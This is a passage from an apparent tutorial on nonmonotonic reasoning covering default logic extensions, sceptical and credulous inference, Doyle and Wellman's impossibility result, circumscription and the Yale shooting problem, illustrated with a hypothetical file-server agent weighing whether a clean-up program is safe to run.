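- Quaker : Pacifist / Pacifist
- Republican : ¬Pacifist / ¬Pacifist

Every extension consists of W, the conclusions of some subset of the rules, and whatever follows from them. Two rules therefore give four candidates to test.

| Guess, in addition to W | Rules that remain | Result | Extension? |
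|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both | Pacifist and ¬Pacifist, a contradiction | No |
| Pacifist | Quaker rule | Pacifist | Yes |
| ¬Pacifist | Republican rule | ¬Pacifist | Yes |
| Pacifist and ¬Pacifist | Neither, because a contradiction implies everything | W alone | No |

So there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. In each, the belief about Nixon blocks the only rule that could have led to the opposite conclusion.

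The conflict arises because both generalisations allow exceptions. Brewka and colleagues illustrate this with a professor who chairs her department. If W contains the rule that chairs never teach, the theory has one extension, in which she does not teach. If that rule is only a default, the theory has two extensions, as with Nixon.

An extension is a set of statements, and it does not record which rules support which beliefs. Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (1986), quotes Reiter on the need for a working system to store, with each belief, the default assumptions behind it. An ATMS could keep this record by treating each use of a rule as an assumption.

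### Theories with no extension

Some default theories have no extension. Suppose W is empty and the only rule is : p / ¬p, which means "if it is consistent that p, conclude not-p". Every guess at an extension then fails. If the guess does not contain ¬p, the rule applies and adds it. If the guess does contain ¬p, the rule does not apply, and nothing else supports ¬p.

Normal rules avoid this problem. A rule is normal if its consistency condition is the same as its conclusion, as in both Nixon rules. Reiter proved that a theory with only normal rules has at least one extension. Adding another normal rule may enlarge an extension or create new ones, but it never destroys one.

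A seminormal rule has a stricter consistency condition, made up of the conclusion and something more. For example, the rule about Republicans could become

Republican : ¬Pacifist ∧ ¬Quaker / ¬Pacifist

This means that Republicans are normally not pacifists unless they are Quakers. Since Nixon is a Quaker, the rule does not apply to him, and the only extension is the one in which he is a pacifist. Seminormal rules can therefore settle conflicts, but they bring back the risk of having no extension. Suppose three servers follow these rules:

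- Server 1 is in charge unless server 2 is.
- Server 2 is in charge unless server 3 is.
- Server 3 is in charge unless server 1 is.

If server 1 is in charge, server 3 is not. Server 2 is then in charge, which leaves no reason for server 1 to be. The same happens starting from server 2 or server 3. If no server is in charge, all three rules apply at once. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and a programmer who added them months apart might not notice the loop.

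### A decision that depends on the extension

The file-server agent could face a conflict like the one about Nixon. Suppose it has a rule that programs from the company's maintenance team are normally harmless, and another that programs which build folder names as they run are normally harmful. The clean-up program fits both descriptions, so there is one extension in which it is harmless and running it saves the orders, and another in which running it destroys the customer records.

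Suppose the lost orders would cost £20,000 and the lost records £1 million. Running the program is then better only if the probability of harm is below 2%. If the records were worth only £25,000, running it would be better at any probability below 80%. The default theory and its two extensions are the same in both cases, because default rules don't include costs or probabilities.

The people who write the rules may have already weighed the consequences of relying on them. Doyle (1988) argues in *On Universal Theories of Defaults* that a reasoner should adopt an assumption when the expected benefit of holding it exceeds that of not holding it. His example is assuming each morning that his car will start. Checking the engine, electrics and transmission every day would be a lot of work, and if the assumption is wrong, he has only packed the car for nothing. But someone who writes such a rule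 cannot foresee every case in which an agent will use it, and the agent may apply it where a mistake would do far more harm.

Doyle also points out that the best assumption to act on may not be the most probable one. A visitor to an army base who cannot read the insignia does well to address a soldier as "colonel". The soldier is probably of lower rank, but the mistake is flattering and the soldier will correct it. Similarly, an agent might do well to treat a program as harmful even if it is probably harmless.

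### Credulous and sceptical inference

Credulous inference accepts whatever holds in at least one extension. For the clean-up program, it accepts both "harmless" and "harmful", so the agent still has to choose an extension before it acts. If the agent takes the first one it finds, the choice may depend only on the order in which someone typed the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a more sensible use for credulous inference, laying out the possible conclusions so that the reasoner can choose between them on other grounds, such as its values. The file-server agent would then see both outcomes and could compare how bad each would be.

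Sceptical inference accepts only what holds in every extension. The agent would conclude neither that the program is harmless nor that it is harmful, but it would still conclude that the program would free enough space, because both extensions contain that. This policy is safer if the agent runs only programs it believes to be harmless and waiting does little harm. However, the deadline still applies when the agent has no belief about whether the program is harmful.

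Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, adapt the example of Buridan's ass to show how scepticism can fail. A hungry donkey prefers nearby food to distant food, and apples to hay, but the hay is nearby and the apples are far away. If the donkey refuses to choose until its preferences agree, it will starve, although either meal would have kept it alive.

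Doyle's 1988 paper gives a more realistic case. A doctor knows that a patient has one of several diseases but not which one, and the treatment for each would harm a patient who had one of the others. If the patient will probably recover anyway and the side effects are severe, the doctor should wait. If the side effects are mild, guessing is reasonable. If the patient will probably die without treatment, the doctor should guess even though the side effects are severe. The conflict between the diagnoses is the same each time, so no fixed choice between credulous and sceptical inference would suit all three cases.

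Sceptical inference can also accept more than it should. Suppose Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, nobody is both, and hawks and doves are all normally interested in politics. Nixon is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, and he is interested in politics in both. A sceptical reasoner therefore accepts that he is interested in politics, although each argument for this relies on his being a dove or on his being a hawk, and the reasoner accepts neither. Logicians call this a floating conclusion. It would be false if Nixon were neither a hawk nor a dove and did not care about politics. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher John Horty's view that floating conclusions are acceptable when drawing conclusions is valuable compared with the harm of being wrong, and that reasoners should avoid them as that harm increases.

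A theory with no extensions causes worse trouble. Every statement trivially holds in all of its extensions, because there is none in which the statement fails. An agent would be making a serious mistake if it ran the program just because it found no extension in which the program was harmful. It would first need to check that at least one extension exists.

### Ranking the rules

The agent could also rank its rules and apply the higher-ranked one when two conflict. A common way to rank them is by specificity, which favors the rule about the narrower class. Every penguin is a bird, so the rule that penguins normally do not fly takes priority over the rule that birds normally fly. Specificity does not help with Nixon, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subset of the other.

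Specificity can also conflict with reliability. Doyle and Wellman borrow an example from Ronald Loui about whether the New York Mets will win today's baseball game. The Mets are at home, Dwight Gooden is pitching and Keith Hernandez is playing, and there are statistics for each of these conditions. The most specific evidence comes from earlier games that met all three, but there may have been so few of these that the results for all home games are a better guide.

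Even when everyone agrees on a ranking, it may be unclear how to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a pattern that we can fill in as follows, with the highest-ranked rule first:

1. Programs that run with full privileges are normally dangerous.
2. Clean-up programs are normally not dangerous.
3. Clean-up programs normally run with full privileges.

One approach is to keep applying the highest-ranked rule that is currently usable. At first the agent knows only that it has a clean-up program, so it cannot yet use the first rule. It applies the second and concludes that the program is not dangerous. It then applies the third and concludes that the program runs with full privileges. The first rule's condition is now met, but its conclusion, that the program is dangerous, contradicts what the agent already believes. The agent therefore keeps the second rule's conclusion,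 even though the first rule ranks higher.

Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter argued that it is better in such a case to accept the conclusions of the first and third rules. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub replied that the rules are incoherent. Horty disputed this by interpreting the rules in terms of commands instead of beliefs. On this reading, the rules make sense and Brewka and Eiter's answer is right. Their answer also seems safer for the file-server agent.

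### Doyle and Wellman's impossibility result

An agent with thousands of rules could not rely on its designers to foresee every conflict. Doyle and Wellman asked whether a general method could combine the rules automatically. They treated each rule, or broader principle such as specificity, as a criterion that ranks possible states of belief from better to worse. The method must then combine these rankings into one, which is the same problem economists study when they ask how a group should combine its members' preferences.

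Majority voting is an obvious method, but it does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three criteria rank the possible conclusions about Nixon as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaker criterion | Pacifist | No conclusion | Not a pacifist |
| Republican criterion | Not a pacifist | Pacifist | No conclusion |
| Caution | No conclusion | Not a pacifist | Pacifist |

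Two of the three criteria rank "pacifist" above "no conclusion", two rank "no conclusion" above "not a pacifist", and two rank "not a pacifist" above "pacifist". These majority rankings form a cycle, so none of the three options is best.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Doyle and Wellman adapted his theorem to default reasoning. They list five conditions that a good method should meet:

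- **Collective rationality.** The method produces a coherent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings.
- **Unanimity.** If some criterion ranks one state above another and no criterion ranks them the other way, the overall ranking agrees.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall ranking of two states depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- **No dictator.** No single criterion always prevails, whatever the others imply.
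- **Conflict resolution.** If any criterion compares two states, the overall ranking compares them too, even if only to rank them equally.

When there are at least three possible states of belief, no method meets all five. Limiting the method to default rules does not avoid the problem, because these rules can still produce the troublesome combinations of rankings. Doyle and Wellman found six normal rules that together rank three states in all six possible orders.

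A method that meets the first three conditions must have a dictator wherever it resolves conflicts. In practice, this leaves a fixed priority order in which each criterion matters only where all those above it are indifferent. This order is rigid, because a criterion near the top prevails even if every criterion below it favors the opposite result. Whenever designers discover a new consideration, they have to decide by hand where it belongs. Doyle and Wellman saw this in the proposed solutions to the Yale shooting problem, in which natural-looking rules permit an extension that nobody intended. Many of those solutions added a new criterion at the top of the order.

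Giving each criterion authority over its own subject does not help. Suppose one criterion alone determines that state 1 ranks above state 2, and another alone determines that state 3 ranks above state 4. If every criterion ranks 2 above 3 and 4 above 1, the overall ranking has to put 1 above 2, 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1, which is circular. This is a version of a paradox that the economist Amartya Sen described in 1970.

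### Ways around the result

Doyle and Wellman discuss several ways around Arrow's theorem. The most direct is to use numbers. The theorem assumes that a criterion can rank one state above another but cannot express by how much. If the criteria have strengths on a common scale, a method can add them up and choose the state with the highest total. Doyle and Wellman doubt that designers would accept this, because people who write default rules usually do so to avoid assigning numbers. For the file-server agent, though, some of the numbers are easy to assign, because lost orders and lost records both have a cost in pounds. The agent would still need the probability that the program is harmful.

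The agent could also relax one of the conditions, by remaining sceptical about the hardest conflicts or by accepting a priority order that usually gives the right answer. Doyle and Wellman note that choosing well between these compromises requires an estimate of how often each kind of conflict occurs and how serious each kind of mistake would be. They also cite the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that majority voting works well enough when there are many voters, but they are unsure whether it applies to default rules.

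The independence condition is the most controversial among economists. Doyle and Wellman say that working programs often violate it because they compare only the alternatives they have explicitly represented. An agent under logical uncertainty is especially likely to violate the condition, because it keeps thinking of new possibilities as it reasons. Noticing a third option could reverse its choice between the first two, even though it has learned nothing new about either.

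Asking only for the best state instead of a full ranking would not be enough, since the proofs of such theorems generally still apply. The theorem rules out a universal method based on rankings alone, but it leaves room for methods that work in particular fields. An agent that looks after one file server may not need a universal method.

### The cost of a consistency check

So far, the reasoner has been able to tell which rules apply. Telling which rules apply is easy in the Nixon example, because the only possible contradiction is between "pacifist" and "not a pacifist", but in general it is the hardest part of default logic.

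To apply the rule A : B / C, the reasoner has to know that its beliefs do not imply ¬B. Showing that no proof of ¬B exists is harder than finding one. In first-order logic, a program can generate every possible proof one after another, so it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If a statement has no proof, the program may run for ever, and its failure to find one so far does not show that none exists. Logicians therefore call provability semi-decidable.

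Reiter pointed out in 1980 that default reasoning in first-order logic is not even semi-decidable. To see why, let W be empty and let the only rule be : p / p. The single extension contains p exactly when logic alone does not refute p. Suppose a program could confirm in finite time that p is in the extension whenever it is. We could run it alongside a second program that searches for a proof of ¬p. One of the two would always stop, so together they would tell us whether any given statement has a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the first program cannot exist.

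Reiter developed a complete proof theory for normal rules and showed how to connect it to an existing theorem prover. The prover can use the rules to build an argument for a conclusion, but it must then check that the defaults it used are consistent with W, and there is no general method for this check.

In propositional logic, which has no "all" or "some", a program can always finish the check by trying every combination of true and false, but reasoning with defaults is still hard. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether a statement holds in some extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and that deciding whether it holds in every extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete. These classes are one level above NP and co-NP. Roughly speaking, the reasoner has to search through sets of rules, and testing each set requires solving problems as hard as ordinary logical deduction. Even an agent that could answer every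 consistency question instantly would still have to do the search, and nobody knows a fast method for it. Limiting the theory to normal rules does not make either question easier in the worst case.

The file-server agent's question is decidable, but the agent is short of time, and its consistency check would take the same few hours of tracing as the proof.

Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński interpret a default theory in Reiter's logic as containing statements about its own theorems. This explains the difficulty, because a default rule then depends on everything that follows from the theory, including consequences no one has yet worked out.

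Doyle (1994), in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, objects that default logic replaced a quick look-up with a test of provability that is slow or impossible. Programmers had introduced default assumptions to speed up problem solving. To apply a rule of the form "A without B gives C", Doyle's own truth maintenance system of the 1970s only had to look up whether A was currently among its beliefs and B was not. Doyle, who helped develop one of the early nonmonotonic logics, accepts part of the blame for this change.

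The look-up would let the file-server agent act in time but, as with step-logic's default rule, a belief may be missing only because the agent has not derived it yet. A practical agent would need some test between the two.

### Perlis's argument that the beliefs become inconsistent

Perlis's 1986 paper raises a problem that would remain even if consistency checks required no computation. He divides default reasoning into three steps. First, the reasoner consults an "oracle" to learn that nothing it knows rules out a conclusion. Then it makes a "jump" from "this is a reasonable assumption" to "this is true". If the conclusion later turns out to be false, the reasoner may need a "fix".

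Suppose the reasoner also knows that default rules sometimes fail, and so believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still holds is false. Perlis calls such a reasoner "Socratic". Suppose it also remembers which conclusions it reached by default, which makes it "recollective". Perlis proved that no reasoner can be both and remain consistent.

His example is a zookeeper who has concluded by default that each of a thousand birds can fly. The zookeeper also believes that at least one of these conclusions is false, which means that not all the birds can fly. But by ordinary logic, the thousand conclusions together imply that they all can. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a reasoner that applied the logic strictly could prove anything.

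The argument depends on the list. Perlis showed that a reasoner that believes some of its beliefs are false contradicts itself only if it can also identify the set of beliefs in question. David Israel had argued earlier that believing this was enough. The records that would let an agent retract a bad assumption also supply the list, which is awkward for assumption tracking.

One reply, which Perlis attributes to Jane Nutter, is that the reasoner should not conclude that a bird flies from the fact that it can tentatively be assumed to fly. The zookeeper would then believe only the tentative statement about each bird, and a thousand such statements do not contradict the belief that one of the assumptions is wrong. Perlis answers that a reasoner believes a statement, in the sense that matters, if it relies on the statement in its plans as though it were true. The zookeeper keeps every cage door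 shut because each bird might fly away, and worries when the vet is late because some of the birds are probably ill. Both habits are sensible, but they depend on beliefs that cannot all be true.

Default logic can avoid the contradiction, but it loses the useful conclusions. If W contains the fact that at least one of the thousand birds cannot fly, there are a thousand extensions, each with a different flightless bird. A sceptical reasoner can no longer conclude that any particular bird flies. It concludes that exactly one bird is flightless, although W establishes only that at least one is. Perlis still judged default logic the best of the three formalisms he examined, which included circumscription.

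Probabilities would also remove the contradiction. If each of the thousand birds independently has a 99.9% chance of being able to fly, it is reasonable to be confident that any given bird can fly and also to think it 63% likely that at least one cannot.

Another solution is for an ATMS to give each bird its own assumption and record all thousand together as a nogood. Any 999 of the assumptions would still be consistent, and each conclusion would keep its label. If an agent ran a thousand clean-up programs, each on the assumption that it is harmless, the labels would support each run separately. They would not show how the risk builds up across runs, so the agent would need some other reason to keep backups.

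## The missionaries and cannibals puzzle in circumscription

Each default rule about Nixon contains an explicit assumption. People also make assumptions about things they have never thought of, as an old puzzle shows. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries. How can all six cross?

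The usual method describes each situation with three numbers that count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The solver starts at 331 and looks for a way to reach 000, which takes eleven crossings.

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy asked what entitles the solver to use those three numbers. Suppose someone proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle does not mention a bridge, but does not rule one out. If we exclude bridges, they suggest a helicopter, and then a winged horse. If we give up and show them the solution, they object that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

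We could rule out a leaky boat or another way across by adding to the puzzle that the boat is sound and is the only way to cross. McCarthy thought this would be cheating, because people solve the puzzle without any such addition. Real tasks raise the same difficulty. A full rule for crossing a river by rowboat would have to say that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other, and somebody could always add another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

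McCarthy wrote the rule as "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it", and then assumed that nothing prevents it except what the known facts imply. Circumscription is this assumption that exceptions are as few as the axioms allow.

### The formula and minimal models

Let P be the property that as few things as possible should have, such as "prevents the crossing", and let A(P) be the axioms that mention it. In the notation of Brewka and colleagues, the circumscription of P is

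A(P) ∧ ¬∃p [A(p) ∧ p < P]

Here p < P means that everything with the property p also has P, but at least one thing with P lacks p. The formula means that the axioms are true of P but not of any narrower property p.

The formula belongs to second-order logic, which has variables for properties as well as for objects. Halland (1994), in *Circumscriptive Reasoning*, illustrates the difference with mathematical induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then every natural number has it. The principle covers all properties, so it needs a variable for properties. Induction is itself a case of circumscription. McCarthy started from the axioms that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of any natural number is one too. Circumscribing "natural number" adds that nothing else is a natural number, which gives the induction principle.

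The following table adapts some small examples from Brewka and colleagues to the river.

| Axiom | After circumscribing "prevents the crossing" |
|---|---|
| The leak prevents the crossing | The leak is the only thing that prevents it |
| The leak or the current prevents the crossing | One of the two prevents it, and nothing else does |
| The leak does not prevent the crossing | Nothing prevents it |
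| Every storm prevents the crossing | Storms prevent it, and nothing else does |

In the third row, the fact about the leak makes no difference. A reasoner with no information about obstacles would also conclude that there are none.

We can describe the same idea in terms of models, which are situations in which all the axioms are true. One model is smaller than another if the two differ only in which things have P, and everything that has P in the first also has it in the second. A model is minimal if no other model is smaller than it. The circumscription is true in exactly the minimal models, so a reasoner who circumscribes accepts whatever is true in all of them.

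One set is "smaller" than another if it is a proper subset of it, so minimal sets can differ in size. In the circuit that de Kleer and Williams used, we could circumscribe "faulty" after the readings F = 10 and G = 12. The sets of faulty parts in the minimal models would be the four minimal candidates, including the pair [A2, M2], because neither of those faults could explain the readings without the other. After all five readings, only [A2, M2] would remain. The General Diagnostic Engine still allowed for a third fault, which circumscription would rule out.

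### Birds and the predicates that may vary

In 1982 Marvin Minsky argued that logic was unsuited to common sense. According to *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), his example was that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions that people might think of. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, took up the challenge with an abnormality predicate, written *ab*. The rule becomes "a bird flies unless it is abnormal", and the reasoner circumscribes *ab*. McCarthy attached each abnormality to one aspect of a thing, so that a bird that cannot fly may still be normal in having feathers. A single aspect is enough for a small example with three axioms:

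- Every bird that is not abnormal flies.
- Tweety and Joe are birds.
- Joe does not fly.

If Tweety and Joe are the only two objects, the axioms have three models.

| Model | Flies | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tweety | Joe |
| 2 | Tweety | Tweety and Joe |
| 3 | Neither | Tweety and Joe |

Joe is abnormal in every model because he is a bird that does not fly. Model 1 is the one we want. Model 2 is not minimal, because the same individuals fly in model 1 and one fewer bird is abnormal.

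Under the definition so far, model 3 is minimal. The definition compares only models that agree on everything except *ab*, and if Tweety does not fly, he has to be abnormal. Models 1 and 3 are then both minimal, and the reasoner cannot conclude that Tweety flies. The remedy is to let "flies" vary, which means that models may differ in who flies and still be compared. The formula becomes

A(P, Z) ∧ ¬∃p, z [A(p, z) ∧ p < P]

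where Z stands for the predicates that may vary. Model 1 is now smaller than model 3 and is the only minimal model, so the reasoner concludes that Tweety flies. If we add the axiom that Tweety does not fly, only model 3 is left, and the conclusion disappears.

"Bird" is fixed in this example, meaning that it is neither minimized nor allowed to vary. McCarthy's full set of axioms includes the rule that things in general do not fly, which makes every bird an exception. If "bird" and the names of the species could all vary, the reasoner would conclude that there are no birds, because that leaves the fewest exceptions. Adding facts about particular birds, such as Tweety and Joe, restores the expected conclusions about them. Andrew Baker's remedy for the Yale shooting problem also changed what may vary.

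The choice could matter a great deal for the file-server agent. Suppose the agent knows that the clean-up program deletes the archive folder, but not whether the folder contains customer records. Under one of its axioms, any program that deletes customer records is abnormal. If "customer record" may vary, the agent minimizes the number of abnormal programs by concluding that the archive contains no customer records. If "customer record" is fixed, the agent leaves the question open. A designer who had learned from the bird example to let more predicates vary could remove this protection without noticing.

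### One theory where default logic has several extensions

Nixon's case needs two kinds of abnormality. Quakers are pacifists unless they are abnormal Quakers, and Republicans are not pacifists unless they are abnormal Republicans. Nixon is an abnormal Quaker and not a pacifist in some minimal models, and an abnormal Republican and a pacifist in the others.

In the Nixon example, default logic gives two extensions and leaves open whether to choose one. Circumscription gives a single theory, which contains only what is true in all the minimal models. This theory includes the statement that Nixon is abnormal in exactly one of the two ways, but it does not settle whether he is a pacifist. Differences between minimal models therefore always weaken the conclusions, as differences between extensions do under sceptical inference in default logic.

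Conclusions can also become weaker when people would see no conflict between the axioms. In an example from McCarthy, things normally do not fly, birds are an exception to that rule, canaries normally fly, and Tweety is a canary. The axioms do not include the fact that canaries are birds, so the reasoner cannot tell whether Tweety is an abnormal thing that flies or an abnormal canary that does not.

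One solution is prioritised circumscription, which minimises some kinds of abnormality before others. If the reasoner minimises abnormal canaries first, it concludes that Tweety is a normal canary and flies. McCarthy hoped this would prove the most natural form of circumscription, but he had no general method for setting the priorities. Designers would have to set them by hand, as Doyle and Wellman found with default rules.

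### Axioms with no minimal model

Suppose the file server's security certificate will expire on some day and remain expired on every later day. The agent does not know the date, and under its axioms every day has a later one. It circumscribes "expired" to assume that the certificate is expired on as few days as possible.

If the certificate expires on day 10, it is expired from day 10 onwards. The axioms would also be true if it expired on day 11, which would remove day 10 from the list of expired days. A later expiry date always gives a smaller model, so there is no minimal model.

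The axioms are consistent, but their circumscription is not. It requires a set of days that satisfies the axioms and has no smaller set that also does, but every set that satisfies them has a smaller one that does too. From this contradiction the agent could prove both that the certificate is valid today and that it has expired. Etherington, Mercer and Reiter (1984) pointed out this kind of failure in *On the Adequacy of Predicate Circumscription for Closed-World Reasoning*. An agent that relied on circumscription would have to rule out such inconsistency beforehand, just as an agent that uses default logic has to check that an extension exists.

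Brewka and colleagues report that circumscribing consistent axioms always gives a consistent result if no function symbols vary and the axioms are universal, meaning that they make claims about all objects and never claim that some object exists. The certificate axioms are not universal because they include the claim that there is some day on which the certificate expires. A restricted form of circumscription avoids the inconsistency altogether, but Besnard, Mercer and Moinard (1989) showed in *The importance of open and recursive circumscription* that it is too weak, because it misses conclusions in some important theories for which the standard form works properly.

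The agent could also use a calendar that ends. There would then be a minimal model, in which the certificate expires on the last day. This is consistent, but an agent that believed it would put off renewing the certificate until then.

### The cost of finding minimal models

In propositional logic, a program can test whether a model is minimal by checking that the axioms imply each exception in it, given the fixed facts and everything that is normal in the model. Joe's abnormality passes because he is a bird that does not fly. Tweety's abnormality in model 3 fails once "flies" may vary, because the axioms do not imply it.

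Each test is a problem in ordinary deduction, but a program may have to search many models. Brewka and colleagues report that deciding whether a statement is true in all minimal models is Π₂ᵖ-complete, the same class as sceptical inference in default logic. The problem is much harder in first-order logic, because circumscription turns the axioms into a second-order formula, and no program can confirm every consequence of such formulas, however long it runs. Programs exist for restricted classes of axioms, and some circumscriptions reduce to first-order formulas that an ordinary theorem prover can handle.

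In other cases somebody has to guess the answer and then verify it. McCarthy did this with an interactive theorem prover called EKL. He wanted to show from five axioms about birds and ostriches that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. He had to specify which things he expected to fly and which to be abnormal, and the proof then took 21 steps. He reported that no reasoning program yet used circumscription.

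EKL could not perform the circumscription itself, so McCarthy entered the result as an assumption on line 4 of the proof. EKL then listed line 4 as a dependency of the conclusion. An ATMS would record much the same thing in a label. But line 4 covers every bird at once, so if one bird turned out to be an unexpected exception, the record would not separate conclusions about that bird from conclusions about the others. Separating them would require an assumption for each bird, as in the zookeeper example.

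### A danger that nobody named

McCarthy worked through a plan to move block A onto block C. Under his axioms, the move succeeds unless something prevents it, and the axioms list some things that would. Circumscribing "prevents" limits the obstacles to those listed, so the move will succeed if A and C are both blocks, nothing is on top of either, and A is not too heavy. The program can then check each of these conditions.

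The file-server agent could produce a checklist for the clean-up program in the same way. If its designer had listed blank folder names as a danger, the agent would have to establish that the program never produces one. But McCarthy allows a reasoning program to settle some items on the checklist by further circumscription. It may assume that A is not too heavy because, if A were, that would follow from the facts. An agent that assumed in the same way that no folder name was blank would have skipped the most important check.

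The checklist omits any danger the designer didn't think of. Suppose the temporary folder contains a link to the order database, and the clean-up program follows links. If no axiom mentions links, the agent concludes that the program is safe.

Default logic is more limited than circumscription here. McCarthy considers a default that one block is not on another unless the facts imply that it is. The reasoner can apply this default to each block it knows about and conclude that the block is not on A, but it cannot conclude that no block at all is on A. Circumscription would allow that conclusion. This extra strength lets a solver dismiss sea monsters without having thought of them, and it lets the agent dismiss the link in the same way.

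An omniscient agent would find the link, but McCarthy did not expect a program to consider everything. The program circumscribes a sentence representing "the information being taken into account", and whether the result is true depends on how well the program has searched for relevant facts. This suits an agent short of time better than Reiter's consistency check does, because the agent can leave out code it has not traced, although it then also leaves out any danger in that code.

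McCarthy doubted that probabilities would help. To give a sea monster a probability, a reasoner must first include it among the possibilities, and people think of the normal crossing before they think of any monster. This justifies forming the normal picture first, but not acting on it without checking. McCarthy says that circumscription is a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule of conjecture in life. If six people really came to a riverbank and posed the problem, we would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. A program that has made a plan based on that hypothesis may carry it out immediately or first look for facts that would change it. The circumscription formula does not help the program decide because, like a default rule, it does not represent how bad a mistake would be.

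The assumption is much safer when somebody had a duty to mention the exception. McCarthy's example is a customer who orders a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though he never said that his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains about the cost of the top, he is at fault for not telling the builder. The convention works even if most customers' birds cannot fly, because it depends on what customers have to mention. If the company's maintenance team had to flag every program that follows links, a missing flag would be good evidence that this program does not. Without such a duty, the axioms may omit an exception only because nobody checked for one.

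A designer could reverse the assumption by minimising "safe to run" instead of "unsafe to run". The agent would then treat every program as unsafe unless the axioms implied otherwise. McCarthy discusses a similar case in which someone wants to catch a train from a station on the other side of the tracks. If a train may be coming, she should use the bridge. But she should not conclude that a train is coming, or she will think she is too late and give up. Circumscription has no direct way to say that something may be true. The nearest equivalent is to minimise "safe to cross", which McCarthy thought might not be completely satisfactory. The same approach would protect the file-server agent against links and every other unnamed danger, but the agent would have to prove the program safe before running it, and it has no time to do that.

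The best argument for minimising exceptions is that an agent can add a new exception without changing its other axioms. McCarthy points out that "there is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak" does not contradict the puzzle. Once we add it, the reasoner no longer concludes that the boat is usable or that there is no other way across. In the bird example, McCarthy needed only two new axioms for each additional kind of bird that cannot fly. If the file-server agent discovered the link, it could add that a program is unsafe if it follows links out of the temporary folder, and that this program does. It would then drop the conclusion that the program is safe.

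This works only if the original rule has an "unless" clause. If the designer had written only that clean-up programs are safe, the new facts would contradict the rule. The instructions about what may vary may also need updating. McCarthy kept them in a separate list and admitted that adding a new kind of bird was awkward because somebody had to add it to that list as well. Circumscription, like step-logic's default rule, also gives the agent no reason to look for the link before it runs the program.

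## The Yale shooting problem and anomalous extensions

In McCarthy's examples, circumscription can mislead an agent when an axiom is missing. In 1986, two researchers at Yale University published a story whose outcome is obvious to readers, but neither circumscription nor default logic could derive that outcome from natural-looking axioms. The failure was serious because predicting what an action leaves unchanged was one of the main things nonmonotonic logic was supposed to do.

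### The frame problem

Alice is in a room, and Bob and Carol are outside. Bob enters. Anyone can tell that Alice and Bob are now in the room and that Carol is not. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, uses this example to show how little of that follows by ordinary logic. Let the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after Bob enters:

- In₀(Alice), ¬In₀(Bob), ¬In₀(Carol)
- Enter(Bob)
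- ∀x (Enter(x) → In₁(x))

These statements imply In₁(Bob), but they imply nothing about where Alice and Carol are afterwards. The axioms are consistent with Alice having left when Bob came in.

The frame problem is the problem of describing what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. A designer can list the unchanged facts one at a time using frame axioms, such as "if Alice is in the room and Bob enters, Alice is still in the room". An agent that tracks 1,000 facts and has 50 possible actions would need close to 50,000 of these axioms, because most actions leave most facts unchanged.

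People presume instead that things stay as they are, and nearly every plan depends on this. If the file-server agent makes a backup and then runs the clean-up program, it relies on the backup still being there when the program finishes. The presumption has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* notes that $20 in your wallet will still be there after you walk round a shop, but $20 left on the counter may not be.

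Persistence therefore looks like an ideal default, under which a fact stays true through an event unless there is a reason for it to change. Reiter proposed a default rule of this kind in 1980 but did not test it on a specific example. McCarthy later wrote axioms for blocks that can be moved and painted, and he hoped that moving a block would leave its colour unchanged in every minimal model. Lifschitz reports that the colour changes in some minimal models.

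### The gun that unloads itself

The famous counterexample is much simpler than McCarthy's blocks example. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott describe somebody who loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person whom later authors call Fred.

Their notation has three parts. T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s. RESULT(e, s) is the situation that follows when event e happens in s. AB(f, e, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to e in s, so f need not survive the event. There are four axioms:

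1. T(ALIVE, S₀). Fred is alive at the start.
2. ∀s T(LOADED, RESULT(LOAD, s)). After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. ∀s [T(LOADED, s) → AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, s) ∧ T(DEAD, RESULT(SHOOT, s))]. If the gun is loaded, shooting is an exception to Fred's staying alive, and he is dead afterwards.
4. ∀f, e, s [T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))]. A fact survives an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

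Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. The reasoner circumscribes AB, so it accepts as few exceptions as the axioms allow. No axiom gives waiting any effect, and Hanks and McDermott intended it to have none.

By axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S₁. In S₂ it is either still loaded or not.

- If it is loaded, axiom 3 makes AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S₂) true. We can call this the shooting exception.
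- If it is not loaded, it stopped being loaded during the wait. Axiom 4 permits this only if AB(LOADED, WAIT, S₁) is true. We can call this the waiting exception.

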